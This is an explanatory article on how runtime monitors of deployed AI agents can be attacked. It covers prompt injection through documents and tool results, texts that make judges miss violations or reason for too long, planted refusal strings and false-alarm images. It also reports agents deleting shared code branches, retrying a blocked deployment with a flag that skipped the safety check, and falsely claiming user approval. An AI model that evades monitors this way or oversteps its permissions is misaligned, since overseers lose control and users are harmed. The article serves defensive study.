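# Attack surface added by runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems

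## What runtime monitors are and where they sit

A runtime monitor inspects what a deployed AI model receives, computes, writes or does, and can flag, block, escalate or record what it finds. Engineers often call it a guardrail. Developers add monitors because training alone does not reliably make a model refuse harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for their work on monitors at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

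The need for runtime monitors grew when developers turned large language models (LLMs), which produce text, into agents. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it open files, run programs, send messages and change records. A reader can ignore bad text, but the damage from an agent's actions may be permanent, for example if it deletes a database.

A monitor is also software, though, and much of what it reads comes from people the developer has no reason to trust. They can try to mislead it, overload it, learn from its outputs or break into it. A monitor's value therefore depends on what it exposes to attack as well as what it catches, and both depend heavily on where it sits.

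### One request through an agent

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to add up the invoices in a folder and email the total to the company's accountant.

The input check reads the employee's message before the model starts to answer. It returns a yes or no, or a category of harm with a severity. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes such a check in the company's cloud service for OpenAI models. Classifiers score each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a prompt that scores too high gets an error instead of an answer. The invoice request passes. Because an input check runs before the answer exists, it can't take into account what the answer will contain.

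Next comes the model's own computation. An LLM handles text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers and returns a score for harm. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score is high enough, the system can refuse, or pass the case to a costlier monitor. The model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a somewhat deeper probe for a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and theirs has 12.6 million.

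The output check reads the reply while the model is still writing it and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. This "exchange classifier" assesses the prompt, then the reply in batches of tokens, each together with the preceding conversation. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and attackers had found replies that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Testers who tried to break the new system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is about half the rate, but the new system's figure is based on only two cases, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

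When the agent opens the folder, it receives text that the employee did not write. An invoice could contain a line telling the agent to forward the whole folder to a stranger, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A probe scans whatever a tool returns before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. When the agent proposes an action, an LLM reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and returns "allow" or "block". If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person decides.

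Some actions skip that second check. Claude Code lets the agent read files freely, because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits afterwards. The check is meant for actions such as sending an email to an outside address.

Last, a person or program reviews the system's log of prompts, replies, tool calls and verdicts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents that also covers checks before and during execution, lists the uses of such a review as debugging, audit and recovery. The review comes too late to stop the email, but it can lead the operator to suspend an account, reverse a change or repair a monitor that missed something.

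Developers can also use log review to compare safeguards in real use. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model re-graded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved each action by hand, and in 2.4% of those that ran under the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who used each mode and for what work.

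A monitor can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer. A gateway, which relays requests between the agent and its tools, receives the full content of each request, but an agent can bypass it by starting a program that opens its own network connection. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, registers nearly every action but not its content, so it can record that a program contacted an outside address but not what the program sent. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every monitoring position outside the kernel, including the route through a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it. The paper's test workload exercised only four of the 15 routes, so much of this analysis rests on reasoning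 about designs.

### The main kinds

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of monitor. They can be lists of forbidden words, permissions, or conditions such as "never delete outside this folder". They are fast and predictable, and an engineer can read them, but they handle context poorly because a typical rule checks one pending tool call without the history before it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) aims to close this gap. For example, one rule may rightly allow the agent to read the payroll file and another may rightly allow it to send email, but together they allow it to email payroll data outside the company.

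A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text or images for harm and compares the score with a threshold. It can handle wording that no rule-writer foresaw if the case resembles its training examples. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to read an exchange or a proposed action and return a verdict, often after writing out some reasoning. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that judges are attractive for monitoring agents because they can weigh the user's goal, an earlier web page and the next tool call together, and an action's safety may depend on all three. A judge also costs far more to run than a rule.

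Activation probes are useful and take little compute to run. Khatri and colleagues argue that they also give the defender an advantage, because an outside attacker cannot observe the model's activations. That is true, but the attacker can still change the activations without seeing them, by changing the prompt, and Khatri and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate attack for future work. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed the probes now running in Gemini, tested that resistance and report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

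Log review can use any of these methods, or a person, but differs in its timing. The system waits for an inline monitor's verdict before it continues, while an asynchronous monitor reviews records after the system has continued. Some tools can work either way. The Amazon Web Services manual page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes for replies that appear piece by piece. In the synchronous mode, the service holds each piece until the scan finishes. In the asynchronous mode, it sends each piece at once and scans in the background, so a user may read some harmful text before the service blocks the rest. A developer might accept that risk for a chat window, but asynchronous review would make little sense for a bank transfer.

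An inline monitor can stall or crash while the system waits for its verdict. If no verdict comes, a fail-open system proceeds and a fail-closed system stops. Microsoft documents a fail-open design for its content filter. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the response carries an error message that the customer's software has to look for. A fail-closed design would keep unfiltered text from the user, but the customer would have no service while the filter was unavailable.

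### Two errors and one threshold

A monitor can miss a harmful case or flag a harmless one. Its recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its flag rate is the share of all traffic it flags. Its threshold is the score above which it flags a case.

In an invented example, a monitor scores each of 1,000 requests from 0 to 1. Of these requests, 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless.

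| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 20) | Harmless requests flagged (of 980) | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 98 | 95% | 10% | 11.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches nine more harmful requests but wrongly flags 93 more harmless ones. In the middle row, 49 of the 65 flags are wrong because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones, so even a false positive rate that sounds small can overwhelm reviewers.

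The same tradeoff appears in deployed systems. Claude Code checks actions in two passes, a quick, cautious one and then a slower one that reviews whatever the first flagged. Anthropic reports that the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so a single case changes them by about two percentage points.

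Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any reduction in missed harm must come with some loss of usefulness or convenience. This is nearly true by definition for a single monitor with an adjustable threshold, but it is too strong when comparing different monitors. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier one, and held up best under attack of all the systems they tested.

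The choice of threshold depends on whether false alarms or missed harmful cases do more damage. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* sets the default at "medium" on a four-step severity scale. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Developers know the flag rate much better than recall, because they can count flags on live traffic without knowing which requests were harmful. To measure recall, they need a collection of known harmful cases, which new attacks may not resemble.

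Recall should also be compared with that of the alternative, which for Claude Code was a person clicking "approve". Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers worked in a throwaway environment, where people may be less careful than they would be with their own files. Even so, they would have to be far more careful to close a gap that large.

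### The monitor as a target

These error rates apply to a monitor that nobody has tampered with. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can influence the system, extract information from it or disrupt it. Security engineers sort the possible damage by three properties.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. A monitor needs access to whatever it inspects, and it often keeps a copy. If the office agent's monitor stores every tool call in full, its log will contain bank details from the invoices, and an intruder who can open the log can read them without attacking the agent.

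Integrity means that data and decisions are correct and uncorrupted. It fails when an adversary gets the monitor to return a wrong verdict. For example, an agent might propose deleting some files and falsely write that the user approved this earlier, and the LLM judge might accept the claim. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from its judge's input for this reason. It also removes tool results, accepting that the judge sometimes cannot distinguish details the agent looked up from ones it made up.

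Availability means that the service works when people need it. Zhou and colleagues showed that text planted in a document can make an LLM judge reason for far longer than usual before reaching a verdict. In one deployment with several agents, the delay grew by a factor of up to 148, and other agents that shared the judge also had to wait. A time limit does not solve this problem, because when it expires the system must either proceed without a verdict or stop.

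Four adversaries could cause such failures, and they differ mainly in what they can touch.

- A user writes the prompts and reads the replies and refusals, and can usually try again as often as the service allows.
- A third party writes something that the agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, and needs no account on the system. Microsoft has separate names for the two cases, "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks".
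- An intruder in the software supply chain tampers with the packages, plugins or model files that the developer installs. This person may have no need to fool the monitor, if the tampered package can alter it or switch it off.
- The monitored model itself writes the text that the output check reads and chooses the actions that the tool check must judge.

The model belongs on the list even if it has no hostile aim. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an injection has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company tuned its check for the first two because it had real examples of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. Another retried a deployment command that had failed a safety check, this time with a flag that skipped the check.

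## When adding a monitor can increase risk

Adversaries can attack a monitor in all these ways, yet there is a simple argument that adding one can't make a system less safe. Suppose the monitor can only veto, meaning that it can stop a request or an action and has no other power. Suppose also that nothing else changes when the developer installs it. Before, a harmful request had only to succeed against the model. Now it must succeed against the model and also escape the monitor, and two things can't both happen more often than one of them does:

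P(success and escape) ≤ P(success)

If 10 of every 100 harmful requests succeed against the model and the monitor catches 6 of those, 4 get through. If an attacker defeats the monitor completely, all 10 get through, the same number as without a monitor.

Even if the attacker tailors requests to the monitor, every request that works on the monitored system would also have worked without the monitor. The attacker therefore has no more working requests than before, and usually fewer. The number may hardly drop if the wording that works against the model also works against the monitor.

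The reasoning is sound, so a monitor can add risk only where one of the two suppositions is false. The first is false if the monitor can approve actions as well as veto them, because an action that would have waited for a person may now go ahead without one. The second is false more often. The owner may remove other safeguards because the monitor exists, for example by giving the agent wider permissions. An attacker may be able to make the monitor block legitimate work or stall the service, learn information from its verdicts, or steal any data and credentials it holds. The inequality can still be true when a service is stalled or a log is stolen, because it covers only harmful requests that succeed.

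A block can also change what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes two systems that behave identically until the monitor blocks something. After the block, one system ends safely and the other proposes a new harmful action. Testing the agents without their monitors cannot reveal this difference.

Ray then ran an agent through 389 simulated tasks with planted attacks, with and without a monitor. A strict monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only while it was running. The figures for a more lenient monitor were 29 and 22, too close to show that it helped. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour, but some may have succeeded by chance, since an agent's choices can vary between runs. In a larger set of 949 runs, the strict monitor cut successful attacks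 from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### When an automatic approver replaces a person

In an invented example of the approval problem, an agent proposes 100 harmful actions. Human reviewers would let 20 through, and an automatic approver would let 30 through. How many get through when both are used depends on how the developer combines them.

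| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead (of 100) | If the two err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 20 | 20 |
| Approver alone | 30 | 30 |
| Both must approve | 0 to 20 | 6 |
| Either can approve | 30 to 50 | 44 |

Replacing the reviewers with the approver lets through ten more harmful actions, even though the approver stops 70% of those it checks. Keeping the reviewers and adding the approver as an extra veto before them could cut the total to six.

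That last figure assumes that the reviewers stay as careful as before. They may read less closely once they know that something has already checked each action. If they approve more than 20 of the 30 harmful actions the approver sends them, the system is worse off than with no approver. The total of 100 may also rise, because an agent that never waits for a person can attempt more in a day.

Two coding agents now offer this kind of replacement. In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code's automated check the default for its individual and team plans, so the check now decides on many actions that users used to approve by hand. Rules that forbid an action still apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's manual page on permissions. The company also designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. Claude Code also suspends user rules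 that would let commands skip the check, such as a rule allowing all Python programs.

Whether this check adds a veto or removes one depends on the user. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In those sessions, the veto argument applies almost perfectly, since the check can only stop actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. Users who get prompts approve 97% of them. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but many users also likely approve them without reading.

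In the company's study of paid testers, the check blocked 937 commands, 800 of which the tester had approved. The testers blocked six that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943. The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Those commands were plainly dangerous, but it is harder to judge an action that is destructive only if the user didn't want it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. The check has to infer what the user meant, which a user reviewing the action would already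 know. Anthropic accepts that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox where it can run commands and edit the project's files but can't use the network. It asks the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review switched on, a second agent answers these requests instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the feature, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer of exceptions changes. The second agent can approve low-risk actions and, according to OpenAI, high-risk ones that the user has authorised clearly enough.

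*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates Auto-review's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, Codex would have asked the user 720 times.

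In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent had gone too far, and 99.3% of those in which a prompt injection tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. Including deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%. The company's researchers say this is mainly because many of the added cases weren't serious enough to refuse. They give no matching figure for human users, so their results don't show whether replacing human approval with the reviewer raises or lowers risk. They argue, however, that constant approval prompts are also dangerous, because frustrated users turn the sandbox off or write rules that allow almost anything.

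The two companies disagree about what an approver should read. Unlike Claude Code's check, OpenAI's reviewer also gets tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, which give it more context but also more text that an attacker may have written. Neither choice makes an approver reliable against a determined adversary, and OpenAI's testers misled the company's reviewer into approving commands that it should have refused. When an approver is misled, the action goes ahead without any person having seen it. A weakness in a shared approver also affects every customer who uses it, while human reviewers at different companies are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once.

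### Why guarantees for the parts can fail for the whole

A developer who doesn't trust one check may combine several, perhaps ones with mathematical guarantees. Research on image classifiers shows that the combined system may not have those guarantees.

Some image classifiers can certify a label, meaning that no image within a set distance of the input, measured by pixel differences, would get a different label. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied systems that try several such classifiers in a fixed order. The system returns the first certified label and reports it as certified for the system as a whole. If no classifier can certify its label, the system returns the last classifier's label.

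Suppose a system tries classifier A first and uses classifier B only if A can't certify an answer. Given an image of a handwritten 3, A can't certify an answer but B certifies "3", so the system outputs "3" as a certified answer. Now someone changes a few pixels very slightly. B still answers "3", as its certificate guaranteed, but can no longer certify it. A now certifies "8", so the system outputs "8". The system's certificate was wrong even though both classifiers' certificates held, because the small change altered which classifier's label the system used.

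Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this weakness and tried it on existing systems that recognise digits and everyday objects. The attack found a misleading nearby image for up to 88% of the images that a system had labelled correctly and certified. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 11% for a system with a claimed accuracy of 97%, although its best single member had a guaranteed accuracy of more than 95%. They write in the introduction that the combined systems are "almost always" less accurate under attack than their best member's guarantee. In the detailed results, this happened in only seven of 15 settings, all of them with digits, and the attack did much less damage with everyday objects.

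Mangal and colleagues describe a sound way to combine such classifiers by voting. Their method certifies the result only if the winner's certified votes would still win if every uncertified vote went to its closest rival. They say this is hard to make useful on realistic data, because the classifiers must be different enough to help each other but similar enough to agree.

The failure doesn't directly apply to monitors that can only veto. If each monitor can block a request and none can overrule another, then a guarantee that one monitor will block a request and all its small variations also holds for the whole system, because an attacker can't undo that block by changing another monitor's verdict.

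The order of checks can matter again when a later monitor can overturn an earlier block. In Claude Code's two-pass check, a dangerous action goes through if either pass classifies it as safe. This is the "either can approve" row of the table, and it is why the second pass raised the miss rate. The two passes together are still safer than no check, but they can't catch more dangerous actions than the first pass alone.

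### Limits on what filters can catch

Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that every finite set of guardrails has some input that defeats it. If so, no monitor can be complete, which makes it harder to defend removing other safeguards when a monitor is added. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases the argument on an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

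The proof treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. It then considers statements of this form about a forbidden prompt x:

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n."

Suppose that for any n, the checker can verify that no program shorter than n bits outputs some particular forbidden prompt x. Then someone could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement, and then outputs the prompt x it is about. Storing n takes about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, which the checker verified no program that short can do. This contradiction means that the checker cannot verify some true statements of this kind.

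This limit is real, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev concludes from the unverifiable statement that some harmful prompt evades every policy, but the proof doesn't justify that step. Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite rule that no prompt evades. A correct version would have to require that the filter also let harmless prompts through, and the proof includes no such condition.

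Even so, the practical claim may well be true. Testers found ways past even Anthropic's strongest published classifiers. But the theorem establishes only that a successful input exists, and it would hold whether finding one took a minute or a century. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method. NIST's announcement sets the sensible goal of making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. It recommends continually searching for weaknesses, updating regularly and preparing to recover quickly.

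Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of harmful prompts is then finite, so a filter that stored all of them would be perfect. The obstacle is the length of the list, which makes such a filter impossible to build.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a more limited result that fits coding agents better. A gatekeeper reads each program an agent writes and decides whether it may run, under the rule that the program must never perform some forbidden action. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, and the gatekeeper would have to prove it to certify that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that any gatekeeper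 that never certifies an unsafe program must also fail to certify some safe ones.

A gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't certify, so its errors fall on harmless programs, and the theorem doesn't force it to let a harmful one through. Monitoring a program as it runs will also catch any violation when it happens. A time limit makes it possible to decide in advance whether a program will commit a violation, but a gatekeeper that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them up to the limit. In the worst case, then, checking the code first is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. Such cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, so the problem comes mainly from programs designed to cause it.

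*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to lock a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a long computation. In the paper's construction, a prompt that looks harmless contains hidden instructions locked in such a puzzle. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't, so the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompt from a harmless one. An attacker can produce the harmful prompt in about the same time as a harmless one.

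However, the attack takes little effort only against a model with a particular weakness. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists but concede that it may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, and point to the theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a warning, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model has the weakness. The proof also assumes that such puzzles can't be opened quickly, which most cryptographers would accept.

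The main theorem covers filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals, such as many lightweight input classifiers. It doesn't cover activation probes, which have access to those internals, possibly after the model has solved the puzzle. It also doesn't cover a judge with as much computing time as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a capable and trusted judge would still need the untrusted model.

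A second theorem covers filters on the model's replies, including filters that run for longer than the model. For this theorem, Ball and colleagues construct the standard of harm along with the model, so that no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from safe ones. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is fairly easy to recognise in a command that deletes a customer database, but it may not be in their example of a long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain customers.

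The conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety is fair if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model. But a developer deciding whether to add a filter to one model faces a different question, and the veto argument still applies there. A filter that misses every locked prompt can still catch many ordinary ones, and it does no harm unless the developer relies on it to catch the locked ones too.

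### What a runtime check can guarantee

Some guarantees are possible if the developer asks for less. Ray's theory covers a check that runs before each action an agent can't undo. The check can fully enforce a rule if it always receives correct facts, any violation happens at a definite moment, and it can track the history the rule depends on.

A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, and so does "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". "Confirm every payment eventually" doesn't, because there is never a moment when the agent has definitely broken it. "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" is difficult because someone or something has to decide whether the text contains personal information, and an LLM judge will sometimes get that wrong.

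Ray offers a statistical guarantee for a judge that makes mistakes. The developer collects known violations and uses them to choose the judge's threshold. If an agent takes up to H actions in a session and the developer will accept a probability δ of an unsafe session, the judge's probability of missing a violation must be at most δ/H. With 20 actions and a 5% limit, that is 0.25% for each action. The guarantee holds on average over sessions, and only if future violations resemble the collected ones.

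A judge can also meet the target by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and at a 5% limit on misses every judge had to block all 132. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the test used only half of the examples to set each threshold. With 17 or 18 harmful examples, the standard method can't certify a miss rate much below one in 18, however good the judge is. At a 10% limit, one judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. A larger set of examples would probably improve that result.

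An attacker who can alter what the judge reads is a bigger problem. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause within some limit, such as a maximum number of added words. The guaranteed limit on unsafe sessions then rises from δ to

δ + H × η

Ray added the same 16-token text to the input of 11 judges, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. With an η of 0.2 and 20 actions, the formula gives more than 1, which is no guarantee. The developer could compensate with a stricter threshold, but only after showing that η is smaller than δ/H, which is 0.25 percentage points in this example. The smallest of the eight increases was about 80 times that. The daily transfer limit doesn't have this weakness if the check reads the amount from the transfer itself, because adding words to a document doesn't change that amount.

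## Attacks that block or stall a service through its monitor

Ray's 16 added tokens made most of the judges miss more violations. An attacker who can change what a monitor reads may instead try to make it stop harmless work or keep it from reaching a verdict. The veto argument gives no protection against either attack.

In the office agent example, a dishonest supplier's invoice might contain text that makes the monitor flag the email to the accountant as dangerous, so the agent never sends it. Or the text might make an LLM judge take ten minutes to reach a verdict that normally takes seconds. The employee loses the service in both cases, although the agent and its model work as they should.

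### False alarms on demand

A monitor usually reads more than the user's own words. Client software wraps those words in a template, and an agent adds files and web pages. An adversary who controls only the added part can try to make the monitor flag the whole request. Write u for the user's harmless text, t for the normal template and f for the monitor's verdict, where 1 means unsafe. The adversary wants an altered template t′ such that

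f(u + t) = 0, but f(u + t′) = 1

for as many different u as possible, because the adversary doesn't know what the victim will ask next. An adversary who can reach the monitor's training data has another option, which is to leave the template alone and change f.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) set out this threat in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, whose first version dates from October 2024. They inserted short texts into harmless requests, such as general questions, maths problems and programming tasks, and counted the refusals. They tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, and chat models that refuse requests themselves, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table gives the highest share of harmless requests that each adversary blocked, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

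| What the adversary can do | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert text, after studying a copy of the monitor | 98.9% | – | – |
| Insert text, after sending test queries only | 86.6% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Corrupt the training data | – | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Corrupt the training data and insert a trigger phrase | – | 77.8% | 12.5% |

An adversary with a copy of the monitor to study often needed only 30 to 40 characters of text, which didn't have to make an obviously harmful request. The text worked best at a fixed place, such as the end of the request. At a random place, it blocked 83.5% of requests to the newer Llama Guard 3 but only 53.5% of those to the first Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false positives.

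Attack text developed for one monitor may not work on another. The texts developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests to its predecessor but 0.7% of those to GPT-4o.

The attack needed only 10 corrupted training examples, or 20 for the version with a trigger phrase. The phrase was an ordinary instruction that a person reading the template would be unlikely to question. However, the results come from retrained chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about a separate monitor.

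All these percentages apply only if the adversary already has access to the victim's template or the developer's training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a flaw in the client software or a fraudulent template could provide it. But someone who can rewrite files on a victim's computer can usually do something worse than cause refusals. They answer that refusals are harder to notice than a crash, which is a fair point about sabotage. The attack would be more worrying where an adversary can easily add text, as with an agent that reads web pages.

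Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences from research on attacks that get harmful requests past a monitor. One makes random changes to the text before the monitor reads it, and the other adds protective text. Both reduced the attack's success, but the protective text and one form of random change made the monitor too inaccurate for ordinary use, as recall fell below 30% and the false positive rate rose above 10%. For the altered template, they recommend that a person inspect what the client software is sending if many requests suddenly fail.

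### False alarms from altered photographs

An adversary who uses images doesn't need access to the victim's computer. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who makes tiny changes to harmless photographs and posts them publicly. A user might download one, such as a street scene, and ask an online service to brighten it. The service's monitor reads the photograph and the request together and rejects them as violent or sexual content.

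The adversary in this study has a full copy of the monitor but can't know what the user will write. Not knowing the prompt makes the attack harder. An earlier method triggered Llama Guard 3 Vision 96.5% of the time with the prompts used to prepare the images, but only 68.7% with realistic new prompts.

Shi and colleagues' method alters a photograph so that the monitor's internal representation of it resembles those of unsafe images, which makes the user's words matter less. They tested it on 200 photographs and four openly available monitors. Changing each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps on a 255-step scale triggered false alarms for 70% to 86% of realistic requests.

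The adversary could also usually choose which violation the model reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision gave the targeted label 80.6% of the time for "violent crimes" and 79.8% of the time for sex-related crimes. A service that suspends accounts automatically might therefore suspend a user for uploading a picture of a street.

An image prepared for one monitor triggered another less than 4% of the time. This seriously limits the attack, because the adversary must know which monitor a service uses and have a copy of it. Shi and colleagues point out that a hostile competitor might welcome the limit, since the images wouldn't disrupt the competitor's own service.

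The same result suggests a defence they didn't test. A service could run each rejected image through a second, different monitor and send those with conflicting results to a person.

Shi and colleagues tested only routine image processing as a defence. Without processing, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time. Compression reduced that to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%. All three need little computation, but none would restore a usable service to someone who depended on those images.

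### Planted refusals outside research

Attackers already use text designed to trigger refusals, mostly against security scanners. Many security teams ask an LLM whether a suspicious program is malware. The LLM often has its own safety filter, which blocks the reply if text in the program triggers it. If the team's software treats a missing reply as "nothing found", the scanner misses the malware.

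ESET, a security company, found such text in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script installed more malware. The text was in a comment, which resembled a request for help with a nuclear weapon and had no effect on what the script did. SC Media reports that researchers at Socket, another security company, found similar text in malicious Python packages and thought it was probably there to provoke a refusal.

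Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested the trick in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Cohen gave several models a file from the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through JavaScript packages. Claude's filter stopped the analysis in every setup. Gemini's filter stopped it when a program called the model, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

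In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malicious code before the filter deleted its reply. A more capable model wouldn't have helped, because the filter would still have removed the answer. Cohen warns that the results apply to particular setups and will change as companies adjust their filters.

These cases show that attackers are trying the method, but neither ESET nor Cohen identifies a victim whose scanner missed malware because of it. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the text can derail weak systems that consult an LLM first, but rules that look for suspicious code still work.

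Cohen proposes treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to another kind of check. The planted text is also useful evidence that the package is malicious, since a legitimate package has little reason to contain text meant to manipulate an AI scanner.

One attack could deny service to users even when the filter made no error. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude stop replying, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could put the string in a document, web page or shared chat could stop Claude there too. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later request also failed until someone removed it. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

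*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an unverified first-hand account, describes an agent that stopped repeatedly after someone put the refusal string on a Wikipedia discussion page. Its sessions ended without an error message, so the attack looked like a timeout or a bug. The first clue was a series of policy violations in the logs. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't solve the problem, and the search for the cause lasted another twelve hours. If the account is accurate, this was a real denial of service through a monitor, although it relied on a special string that no longer works.

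Frichette recommends that operators set an alert for sudden rises in refusals and clear the affected history before retrying. These measures would also help against other planted refusals.

### Judges that reason for too long

A safety classifier that returns only a score does about the same amount of work on any two texts of equal length. An LLM judge may do much more work on one than on the other, because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict and has no fixed stopping point. Every extra token takes computing time, so an attacker can slow the judge by making it write more.

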